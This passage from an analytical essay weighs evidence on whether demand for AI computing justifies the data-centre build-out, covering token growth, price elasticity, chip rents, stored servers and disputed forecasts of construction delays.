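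A price cut also doesn't show how much less computing a model uses, let alone how much less energy. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* credited greater efficiency, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Both explanations could be right, and outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% came from using less computing. The IEA avoids this problem by estimating energy use directly, and finds that the energy needed for a given task falls at least tenfold a year, but this estimate too describes a fixed task.

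Even tokens don't measure computing consistently. Demirer and colleagues explain that writing a token takes more computing than reading one, and that reusing text a model has already processed takes much less than processing it again. An AI agent may send the same long instructions at every step, so its token count rises much faster than the computing it needs.

### How fast use is growing

Google's monthly token count rose from about 9.7 trillion to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years (Jing, 2026, *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges*). That is a 330-fold rise, or about 18-fold a year. China's daily count passed 140 trillion in 2026, a thousandfold rise since 2024 (Hale, 2026, *Today, the token economy is emerging*).

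Totals like these include a lot of use that nobody pays for directly. In October 2026, Google reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that let software call its models. The blogger O’Shei (2026) argues in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* that a significant part comes from Google's own search engine and office software, but gives no breakdown. If Google adds an AI answer to every search, its token count jumps whether or not users want those answers.

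Paid use is better evidence of demand, and it has grown quickly too. On OpenRouter, customers bought 44 times as many tokens in one week of November 2026 as in one week of January, and spent 7.6 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). But Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running AI models. Its customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, and some of its growth probably comes from customers who previously bought elsewhere. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 4.7-fold rise in spending among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses.

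Agents account for much of the new use. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2026, coding and general-purpose agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter, and that programming made up half of the tokens the marketplace could classify.

AI computing capacity has grown much more slowly than the number of tokens. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If Google's 18-fold growth in tokens were typical, and the share of computing used to serve customers stayed the same, computing per token would have fallen by a factor of about 5.5 a year. This rough calculation covers only the use that available chips allowed. Capacity was short, so customers might have used more if they could.

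Newer chips can also run more agents than you would expect from their raw speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as calculations per second. A forecaster who counts only calculations per second would therefore underestimate how many agents the new chips can run.

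Some forecasters already expect use to grow much more slowly. *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) describes a projection that global use will rise from 5 billion tokens a second to 317 billion by 2030, or about 2.8-fold a year. If computing per token kept falling 5.5-fold a year, the computing needed would halve every year, even though token use would rise 63-fold over the four years. For demand for computing to grow, the average token would have to come from a much more demanding model than the 5.5-fold figure assumes.

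### The rebound argument

Many bulls, who expect demand to justify the build-out, argue that greater efficiency will itself create demand. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. This became known as the Jevons paradox, a case of what economists call the rebound effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) notes that the paradox requires elastic demand, meaning that buyers respond strongly to price.

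Price elasticity measures that response. If the elasticity is 1.2, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.2%. For larger changes, with everything else held constant:

growth in use = (fall in price)^elasticity

growth in spending = (fall in price)^(elasticity − 1)

Both changes are multiples, so 13 means a 13-fold fall in price. When prices fall, spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. The same is true of total computing if prices fall in proportion to the computing each task needs.

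In the earlier example, a 13-fold annual fall in price leads to 20-fold growth in use if the elasticity is 1.17, and to 10-fold growth if it is 0.90. Over five years, that small difference in elasticity determines whether spending rises 8.6-fold or falls by nearly three-quarters.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 13-fold fall in price would raise use only sixfold and cut spending by about half. But spending would still rise if better models and new customers were enough to more than double use each year at unchanged prices. An elasticity below one therefore shows only that lower prices alone would not raise spending.

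Past growth in electricity use fits the rebound argument but doesn't establish it. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports that Meta found its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. For data centres in general, *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that workload rose by 340% while energy use rose by 20–70%. Efficiency gains offset most of the growth in workload, but the totals cannot show how much of that growth would have happened without them.

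### How buyers respond to price

Dividing growth in use by the fall in price gives a crude elasticity. The last column below shows this ratio, calculated with logarithms and on the assumption that all growth in tokens was due to price.

| Customers | Tokens | Spending | Average price | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | −83% | 2.1 |
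| OpenRouter, latest four-week comparison | +39% | About 0% | −28% | 1.0 |
| Ramp customers | 11.1-fold | 4.7-fold | −58% | 2.8 |

These figures are probably too high, because models improved and more companies adopted AI over the same period. They are also unstable. EconoTimes reported that OpenRouter's own measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. Flat spending alongside rising use points to an elasticity of about one. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, instead reads the flat spending as a sign that elasticity is approaching zero, but in that case falling prices would hardly have increased use.

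Optimists and pessimists can look at similar data and emphasise different parts. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the Jevons paradox at work. Fortune (2026) reported his view alongside figures showing that token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023 and that spending had doubled since late 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used together to estimate the price elasticity of demand. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that token volumes are rising about as fast as prices are falling, so cheaper AI alone won't increase revenue. *Jevons or Bust*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, finds it "a little hard to tell" whether price is what holds demand back.

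Most studies designed to isolate the effect of price find elasticities near or below one. Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, compared daily price changes among companies offering the same model and found an elasticity just above one for each provider. Part of that response comes from customers switching providers, which doesn't add to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore consider a short-run Jevons effect unlikely for the market as a whole.

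Zhang and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model version, but they warn that the figure may be too low. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, customers will seem less sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity below one would also mean that sellers could earn more by raising prices, which profit-seeking sellers would be expected to do. Two other analyses of OpenRouter data had similar results. *State of AI* (2026) found demand inelastic overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect for very cheap models, and *Tokens Aren't Fungible* estimated an elasticity of almost exactly one.

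Demand for conventional cloud computing has a longer record than demand for AI computing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimated demand elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and later studies that found 0.63–0.94 and about 0.5. Demand may have become less elastic as the market matured, though the studies also used different methods and settings.

A temporary discount in 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI halved the price of Terra and Luna on the marketplace from 27 July to 14 August. Together with OpenAI's general price cuts on 30 July, this made Luna 90% cheaper and Terra 60% cheaper. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, which was not discounted. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna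 and 1.9 for Terra.

Use of Terra and Luna might have grown quickly even without the discount, because all three models had launched on 9 July. Their prices doubled when the discount ended, yet average use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. It is also hard to tell new work from work that customers moved between models. OpenRouter reports that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's rivals. But shares add up to 100%, so rivals would lose share even if all of the extra use were new. Most of the major rivals processed more tokens during the discount, although Anthropic did not.

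Forecasters need to know how the whole market's demand responds to price over several years, which is harder to measure than the short-run response or the response for one model or provider. Estimates for one model or provider tend to overstate the market's response because they include customers who switch from other models or providers. Short-run estimates tend to understate it because they miss the products companies will design once AI is cheap enough. No one has shown which bias is larger.

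Researchers also disagree about whether demand for better AI has a limit. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has no natural limit as long as more computing gives better results. Buyers do pay for quality. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much as open ones on average. But Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of use, customers chose models well below the best available. For many tasks, a cheaper model is good enough, and further progress would reduce the computing those tasks need.

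### Training and inference

Separating use from efficiency works best for inference, where the amount of computing depends on the tasks customers bring. Training has no comparable count of tasks. A developer sets a budget, and if training becomes more efficient, the developer can use the same budget to train a better model, so efficiency gains may not save any computing.

There is little reliable data on how AI computing divides between training and inference. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts inference at 60–70% of AI electricity use in 2024, up from about a third in 2023, but also cites a projection that it will reach about two-thirds by 2026. That projection is within the range the paper gives for 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of a trend.

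Bulls expect both parts to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that more computing for training and inference is fundamentally what allows AI to advance. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Competition also makes it hard for developers to stop training new models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half of its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer versions from rivals.

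Bears, who expect demand to fall short of the build-out, can take the same result as a sign that demand for training could drop quickly. A developer that must replace its product every few months depends on investors to keep funding the next one, and it could cut training much faster than customers would give up tools they use every day. If training took 35% of AI electricity, halving it would cut the total by about 18%. With the 20% share that Smith and colleagues assume for 2030, the cut would be 10%. A shift to inference would make demand depend more on customers and less on developers' ambitions.

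The shift would also change how many servers a given amount of computing requires. At the LBNL study's utilisation rates of 80% in training and 20% in inference, the same amount of computing would take four times as many servers for inference as for training. Agents that work through the night could narrow that difference by evening out the load. A forecast could then be right about the growth in AI use and still overestimate the number of chips needed.

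## Do full data centres prove that demand is there?

Most figures on the growth of AI use come from a period when cloud companies were short of chips, or of power to run them. The figures therefore record what the companies could supply. Demand is censored when sales cannot rise above the available supply, so nobody can observe how much more customers would have bought:

observed use = the smaller of demand and capacity

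If data centres can supply 100 units of computing, they will be full whether customers want 110 units or 300. Occupancy will differ between the two cases only when capacity grows.

| | Customers want 110 | Customers want 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Use when capacity is 100 | 100, none idle | 100, none idle |
| Use when capacity is 200 | 110, with 90 idle | 200, none idle |

A company's occupancy figures would be the same whether demand was slightly above its capacity or more than double it. If the company then doubled its capacity, almost half of it would stand empty in the first case, and there would still be a waiting list in the second.

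Full data centres show that demand at least matches current capacity, so the minimum level of demand rises as capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If data centres were about full at both the start and end of that year, customers now want at least 260 units of capacity for every 100 that existed at the start. That would rule out a forecast that demand would stay at 110 units. But filling another 2.6-fold expansion would take demand for 676 units, and today's occupancy cannot show whether that demand exists.

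### Rental prices for chips

A shortage is always a shortage at some price. Where rents are free to move, they rise until the remaining customers want no more than there is. The size of the rise then gives a clue to the hidden demand, if the price elasticity is known:

price multiple = (demand at the old price ÷ capacity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

| Demand at the old price, with capacity of 100 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
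|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | +21% | +10% | +5% |
| 300 | +800% | +200% | +73% |

Silicon Data compiles an index, which Goldman Sachs tracks, of the price of renting an Nvidia B200 GPU on demand from companies other than the hyperscalers. In October 2026 it stood at $6.01 an hour, according to *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. That was 40% above January's low of $4.29 and just below March's record of $6.11.

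With an elasticity of one, a 40% rise in rents means customers would have wanted 140 units at January's price for every 100 available. The figure is 127 with an elasticity of 0.7 and 196 with an elasticity of two. In most studies, AI users respond to price with an elasticity near or below one. If renters of chips do the same, the rents suggest a moderate shortage, not a hidden demand three times the size of capacity.

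The starting date matters a lot because January was the low point of the year, and rents hardly changed between March and October. Flat rents mean that demand at that price grew about as fast as supply. If supply in this market grew at Epoch AI's worldwide rate, both supply and demand rose by about 75% in those seven months.

The index also covers only part of the market. Long contracts tie up much of the world's capacity, so a few urgent buyers can move the price of the rest. An AI developer spending investors' money can bid as much as one with paying customers. Rents also rise when something limits supply, even if demand has not grown. Chips provide no computing until they are installed, so there can be a surplus of chips and a shortage of running ones at the same time.

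Rich Privorotsky, a Goldman Sachs trader whom 龙 quotes, noted that even the A100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020, still earned a respectable rent, although in theory it should have lost value quickly. He considered the shortage of computing undeniable and good for those who already owned some. He also warned that too much capital was competing for too little powered capacity, and that the resulting repricing could become a risk to the financial system.

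### Statements, waiting lists and contracts

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has repeatedly said that the company is short of capacity. In July 2026 he told investors that Amazon would not meet all its demand for 2026 and probably not for 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By November, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had sold most of its large committed blocks of capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

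"Sold out" has a narrow meaning here, because AWS holds some capacity back for customers who rent without a long commitment. But according to InfoQ, practitioners discussing Jassy's remarks said they had trouble renting even ordinary servers this way and described similar limits at other providers. These complaints are anecdotal, but they come from people who, unlike Jassy, don't have to justify capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026.

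Even an accurate statement of this kind doesn't show how large the shortage is. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That rate, about 2.25 million accelerators a year, measures supply. Customers would take all of them whether they wanted 2.5 million or 7 million a year.

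A company can also be short of capacity for its own projects. S&P Global (2026) concluded from the earnings calls of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that "commercial and captive demand" for AI capacity exceeded supply. Captive demand is the capacity a company wants for its own products and research. No outside customer sets a price on it, and managers can expand or cut it by changing their plans.

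Shortages can last longer than insiders expect. 龙 reports that Prasad Kalyanaraman, who is responsible for AI infrastructure at AWS, said at an internal meeting that he had promised Jassy in 2023 that the shortage would end by 2027. He now expects demand to exceed supply that year too. Customers may have wanted more than AWS expected, or AWS may have built more slowly than it planned.

Scarcity inflates waiting lists, so they overstate how far demand exceeds supply. Suppose ten customers each need 11 units, or 110 in total, and each orders the full amount from two suppliers in case one can't deliver. The suppliers' order books then add up to 220 units. Once one supplier delivers, the customers cancel their orders with the other. A customer that expects to receive only half of its order also has reason to order double what it needs.

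Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2026 that customers wanted to buy up all the AI capacity then available, according to Network World's *AI demand is so high, AWS customers are trying to buy out* (2026). A customer might make such an offer because it has work for all the chips or because it fears that a rival will take them, and the supplier can't tell which from the order alone.

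Binding contracts are better evidence of demand, since the buyer has to pay. A buyer who expected a glut would sign short contracts and wait for lower prices, so long commitments at high prices show that buyers expect scarcity to last. They don't show that buyers will use what they have reserved. *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ratings agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data-centre leases that five hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun. Nobody was using those buildings, and many of them probably had not been built yet.

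Adding up contracts can also count the same demand several times. In the six months to March 2026, hyperscalers signed leases for neoclouds' computing that could be worth over $100 billion in total, according to BloombergNEF. If an AI developer rents computing from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler rents it from a neocloud, and the neocloud rents a building from a landlord, the developer's demand appears in three contracts.

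Some contracts bind the buyer only if the seller delivers on time. The London start-up Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to supply computing to Anthropic, but Anthropic may be able to leave without liability if Nscale misses its deadlines, according to the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). When power is scarce and delays are common, such a clause lets the buyer reconsider when the capacity arrives.

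### Microsoft's pause in 2025

In early 2025, reports that Microsoft was cancelling data-centre leases led many investors to ask whether demand for AI was weakening. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates that Microsoft took more than 60% of newly leased capacity from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. By June 2024, the company had more capacity leased in advance than the four other major hyperscalers combined.

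Headlines focused on 2 GW of leases that Microsoft had cancelled. According to Patel and colleagues, these were non-binding letters of intent, and Microsoft had walked away from considerably more than 2 GW of them. It kept about 5 GW of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. While the letters lasted, they stopped landlords from offering the space to anyone else. Counting them as demand in 2024 would have overstated what Microsoft needed, and their cancellation then made the fall in demand look larger than it was.

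The change was still substantial. Microsoft stopped signing new leases and froze 1.5 GW of its own projects due to open in 2025 and 2026. Photographs of several sites showed some groundwork but no progress on the buildings, although the projects had power and permits. Patel and colleagues therefore treat the slowdown as deliberate. The article's subtitle lists a shift at OpenAI, faster building by Oracle and the Stargate project, and weak adoption of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as part of the background.

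Analysts disagreed about what the leasing freeze meant for the rest of the market. One Wall Street analyst predicted weak orders at Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment. Patel and colleagues, whose firm sells a data-centre model to investors, called this a misreading, partly because much of the 5 GW that Microsoft had kept was not yet in Vertiv's order book. They argued that the freeze was less bad for the market than it seemed and would matter only from 2027.

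Later that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips "sitting in inventory" that it could not plug in (quoted in Zitron, 2026, *Where're All The AI Chips?*). S&P Global found that Microsoft, among other companies, was also short of capacity in early 2026. Investors who had taken the cancelled leases as a sign that demand was falling were wrong, at least for the following year.

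However, Microsoft partly caused its own shortage. Bloomberg reported in September 2026, in an article that Zitron cites, that about 2 GW of the company's 12 GW of capacity was centred on AI chips. The frozen 1.5 GW equals three-quarters of that 2 GW, though some of it may not have been meant for AI and Microsoft may since have restarted some of the work. A company that builds less than it could have will run short at a lower level of demand, so we can't infer from the later shortage how much demand there was.

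### Nvidia servers in Amazon's warehouses

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails about servers the company had bought but could not yet switch on. According to *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips in August, and roughly $3 billion a month after that "for the foreseeable future". Some sites had space for more racks but not enough power, so Amazon put the racks in intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting them into data centres.

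Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre. Under a new process, Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership and pays earlier in the supply chain, because another buyer might otherwise get them. Trying to secure supply before other buyers do also inflates waiting lists, but in this case Amazon pays for the goods.

TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson called keeping finished racks in a warehouse "best business practice". According to SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026), the company confirmed that it regularly stores hardware near its sites but denied lacking an overall plan for installing it. Some storage is normal because, as the research firm Bernstein pointed out, permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and chips are rarely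 ready at the same time.

If a rack costs $4 million, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks, which would draw about 178 MW at 142 kW each. The consultancy Cleanview estimates that Amazon operates 13.9 GW of data centres in the United States, so August's deliveries would need a little over 1% of that capacity.

The emails give the value of racks arriving, and the value in storage depends on how long each one stays:

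value in storage = monthly deliveries × average wait in months

With deliveries of $3 billion a month, an average wait of two months would leave $6 billion of racks in storage, and nine months would leave $27 billion. The published accounts do not include the length of the wait. Waiting is expensive, because 72 GPUs running around the clock at October's B200 rent would earn nearly $950,000 in three months, and the newer GB300s could probably earn more.

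Estimates for the whole industry are much larger. Zitron, who sells a newsletter critical of AI companies' finances, puts "construction in progress" at more than $374 billion and estimates that over $200 billion of GPUs are in warehouses. This accounting category covers assets that a company has paid for but not yet put into service, including half-finished buildings as well as chips. Amazon's figure can also include projects unrelated to AI. Investors can see little of what makes up these totals. GlobeSt (2025) reports that assets not yet in service rose 44% at Alphabet in 2024, to $50.6 billion, and 62% at Amazon, to $46.4 billion, while Microsoft disclosed less.

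A fast build-out produces a large total even when everything runs on time, so the $374 billion isn't evidence of unusual delay. The five hyperscalers' capital spending should exceed $800 billion in 2026. At that rate, $374 billion is less than six months of spending, and a data centre usually takes 12–18 months to build.

Two-thirds of Microsoft's $37.5 billion of capital spending in late 2025 went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and other processors, according to CIO Dive (2026). If the other hyperscalers spend the same share, together they buy about $44 billion of such equipment a month, and the $200 billion, if that figure is right, is four to five months' worth. Bryant notes that Amazon's managers have said they typically buy servers "a few months" before a data centre opens. A typical wait of four or five months would be somewhat long but not extraordinary.

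Zitron argues that buyers take years to install their GPUs. If the usual wait were two years, nearly everything bought in 2025 and 2026 would still be in storage. At the same two-thirds share, that would be about $800 billion, four times the estimate. Some chips could still wait much longer than the average while others go straight into service.

### Chips bought too early, or demand held back by power?

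Bulls and bears largely agree that chips are arriving faster than some buyers can power them. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, quoted by Bryant, wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expect US developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would require. Bulls and bears disagree about what will happen once the power arrives.

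Bears think companies bought chips because everyone else was buying them. Zitron attributes almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth to speculative purchases by hyperscalers and neoclouds. On this view, the shortage hides weak demand. Chips lose value while they sit unused, and newer ones do more work for the same power. A six-month delay uses up a tenth of the life of a chip that would otherwise be useful for five years. A large stock of chips could also come into service just as customers' interest slows.

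Zitron also points to the small share of Microsoft's capacity that runs AI chips. He and the Guardian obtained data showing about 2.2 million GPUs, which he calculated would use nearly 2 GW and cost around $50 billion. But the other 10 GW may be in use too, because Microsoft also runs a large conventional cloud business. A Microsoft infrastructure specialist told Bloomberg that newer AI tools need more CPUs as well as GPUs. Zitron could not confirm whether the data included the chips set aside for OpenAI.

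Bulls read the same facts as a sign that a lack of power is holding demand back. A company that was worried about demand would be unlikely to pay early for racks it can't use yet, and customers are renting the chips already in service, including old ones, at near-record prices. Bryant reports that some experts even welcome the bottlenecks, because they stop capacity from outrunning demand. But this argument partly supports the bears' point, since if delays keep the market in balance, removing them could produce a glut.

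If power were the only constraint, owners could remove old chips and use the electricity for new ones, which do far more work per watt. But many older buildings cannot house a GB300 rack without a refit, so the fact that A100s are still running while GB300s wait to be installed is weaker evidence against the bulls than it may seem.

Stored chips also affect electricity forecasts. Smith and colleagues' LBNL model infers the number of running servers from shipments. They noted that a shortage of silicon was limiting the market when they compiled their data in late 2025, so it was reasonable to expect buyers to install whatever they received. If unpowered racks keep piling up, such a model will count them as running and overstate electricity use.

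### Why server utilisation doesn't settle the matter

Almost nobody outside the companies has measured how heavily the installed chips are used. Such measurements might help settle the argument. If customers have rented chips that sit idle most of the day, demand looks weaker than it does from the sales figures.

That is why Smith and colleagues have to assume figures of 80% for training and 20% for inference. The training figure averages periods of full activity with idle time and intervals when chips are mostly exchanging data. The 2024 edition of the study assumed 40% for inference. The researchers halved it because several industry experts said it was too high, but they found no verifiable data to confirm either number. They took the 20% from an assumption about conventional servers in companies' own data centres.

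Measured utilisation would be hard to interpret anyway. Inference servers have to cover the busiest hour, so average utilisation of 20% could reflect either a severe shortage at peak times or a customer paying for more capacity than it needs. High utilisation is ambiguous too, because an operator can fill idle hours with experiments or cut-price work that would never justify buying more chips.

Data centres could also add supply by using servers' idle time. If better scheduling raised inference utilisation from 20% to 30%, the same servers would do 50% more work. This could reduce today's shortage without any construction, provided that customers were willing to move work away from the peak.

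Electricity meters don't solve the problem, because idle servers draw power too. Suppose that a busy AI server draws 80% of its rated power and that a meter shows average consumption of 40%:

utilisation = (40% − idle power) ÷ (80% − idle power)

If idle power is 20% of the rating, the servers are busy 33% of the time. If idle power is 30%, they are busy 20% of the time, and if it is 40%, they do no work at all. Experts' estimates of idle power range from 20% to 50%, so a meter reading alone could indicate anything from a fairly busy fleet to an unused one.

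### Facts that would separate the two readings

Better evidence would have to show what happens to chips when supply stops being the limit.

| Fact | If power is holding demand back | If companies bought chips too early |
|---|---|---|
| Time that racks spend in storage | Shortens as sites get power | Stays long even where power is available |
| Customers for the stored racks | Most racks already have a paying user | Many have no user assigned |
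| Rents after large new sites open | Hold up | Fall sharply, probably for old chips first |
| Expiring rental contracts | Customers renew at similar prices | Customers leave or demand large discounts |
| On-demand capacity | Remains hard to get | Becomes easy to get without new sites opening |

Amazon and its competitors know how long their racks sit unused and who has reserved them, but they don't publish the figures. Outsiders can follow rents, but a fall in rents wouldn't necessarily mean that demand had weakened. The rent for a B200 chip could drop because customers want less computing, or because a newer chip does the same work for less. Comparing the cost of a fixed amount of work across chip generations would help to separate these two explanations. Even if that cost fell, analysts would need to consider how much capacity had just opened, since rents can decline while total use keeps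 growing quickly.

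## How much of what is announced gets built?

Chips pile up in warehouses when data centres open later than the chips' buyers planned. These delays are hard to measure because few developers publish their sites' progress, so outsiders have to compare announced opening dates with the construction they can see. Two research firms that did this in 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

### Sightline's estimate

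In February 2026, Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the large data-centre capacity due to open worldwide that year would not open by the end of it. Its database listed about 140 projects due in 2026, totalling at least 16 GW. The firm based its estimate on delays in 2025. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), the firm's own summary, reports that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped and that another 10% of projects moved their opening dates with little notice. Latitude Media (2026) instead gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects. Both figures can be right only if the late projects were of average size.

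Wang told Latitude Media that the 2026 projects would probably do worse than the 2025 ones, because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labour and equipment.

Sightline's range of 30–50% is lower than its construction count implies. Data centres usually take 12–18 months to build, so if developers had started only 5 GW of the 16 GW by February, the other 11 GW, or 69%, should miss the year. The range implies that 8–11 GW will open, so 3–6 GW would have to come from projects with no visible construction in February. Either developers would build some of these unusually fast, or the count had missed some work.

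Even if half of the capacity is late, 2026 would be a record year. The 8–11 GW that would open is 1.3 to 1.9 times Sightline's total for 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on course to beat the 2025 record, but this part of the forecast got much less attention.

### How delays became cancellations

Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects in February, but the coverage suggested that many sites would never open. On the day Sightline published, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centres would be late "or may never be built at all". Sightline's own title invited that reading, since it said that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize".

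On 1 April, Bloomberg used the firm's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. It used only the figures for the United States, where about 12 GW of capacity was due in 2026. Semafor summarised the article as saying that nearly half of that year's projects would probably be "delayed or canceled".

Other outlets then changed the claim further. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) put the forecast in the past tense, although the text still called it a projection. TechSpot (2026) applied the worldwide range of 30–50% to the United States alone. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* merged the US and world totals into "12-16GW" of planned US capacity. Tech4Gamers' *50% Of The AI Data Centers In The US Are Cancelled* left out the delays. It also put current US data-centre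 capacity at 4 GW, apparently by counting the third of the 12 GW due in 2026 that was under construction as existing capacity. BloombergNEF estimated existing US capacity at 47 GW.

The claim kept circulating for months. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) presented the February figures as a recent finding. In October, KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) omitted the limit to a single year, with a headline asking why nearly half of "all planned projects" faced delay or cancellation.

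Sightline, which renamed itself Currence in June, has since forecast that roughly half of all announced US capacity, whatever its planned opening date, will never be built. Its founders, Zou and Taylor, made the forecast in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, a letter that also introduced a product for telling real projects from doubtful ones.

### SemiAnalysis's reply

SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, responded on 18 June. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued first that Sightline had left out much of the real construction. By their count, two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. SemiAnalysis inferred that Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, many of them from inexperienced developers who are the most likely to be late.

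Wang's comments to Latitude Media give this some support. Delays were worst among smaller and newer companies, and Amazon, Meta and the Stargate project did not share their timelines. A list of projects with public opening dates will tend to miss companies that keep their timelines private.

The comparison with 5 GW is weaker than it looks because Sightline's figure covers only capacity due in 2026, while Knuhtsen and colleagues do not limit theirs by opening year. Two hyperscalers could have well over 5 GW under construction but open much less than that in 2026.

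The investment bank Jefferies made a more comparable count in June. It found that 24 GW was due in the United States in 2026 and that 12 GW of this was under construction, according to The Register (2026). Sightline had counted 12 GW due and 4–5 GW under construction. Sightline therefore probably did miss a lot of construction, though some of the increase could be projects that broke ground between February and June. But even on Jefferies' longer list, half of the capacity had not started, compared with about 60–65% on Sightline's.

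Knuhtsen and colleagues' second objection was that almost all the capacity Sightline had flagged was at an early stage and never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis considers a project past the riskiest phase once it has at least two out of land, a source of power and permits. It expects projects at earlier stages to open in 2028 or later. For example, APR Energy announced a Texas campus of up to 400 MW in June 2025 and planned to open the first phase in early 2026, though it was still looking for developers and customers. Another Texas developer, Cloudburst, planned a 1.2 GW campus, with only 50 MW opening in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that assigned the full 1.2 GW to that year. Those estimates would count the other 1,150 MW as delayed, even though Cloudburst had never planned to open it in 2026.

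This objection is consistent with much of Sightline's estimate, which was about announced projects. Both firms expected a large part of the announced capacity to miss 2026, but they differ on whether it makes sense to call a project late if its date was never credible. The answer depends on what the estimate is for. A utility told to expect 16 GW wants to know how much of that will arrive. An investor who wants to know how many chips can be switched on needs a forecast of total openings, and the share of announcements that fail is of little use for that.

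### Why a stable forecast can still be wrong

Knuhtsen and colleagues cited the small changes in their own forecasts as evidence that the alarm was misplaced. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had revised its estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers would own in North America at the end of 2026 by about 1%, and its estimate for colocation (data centres that companies lease from a landlord) by less than 5%.

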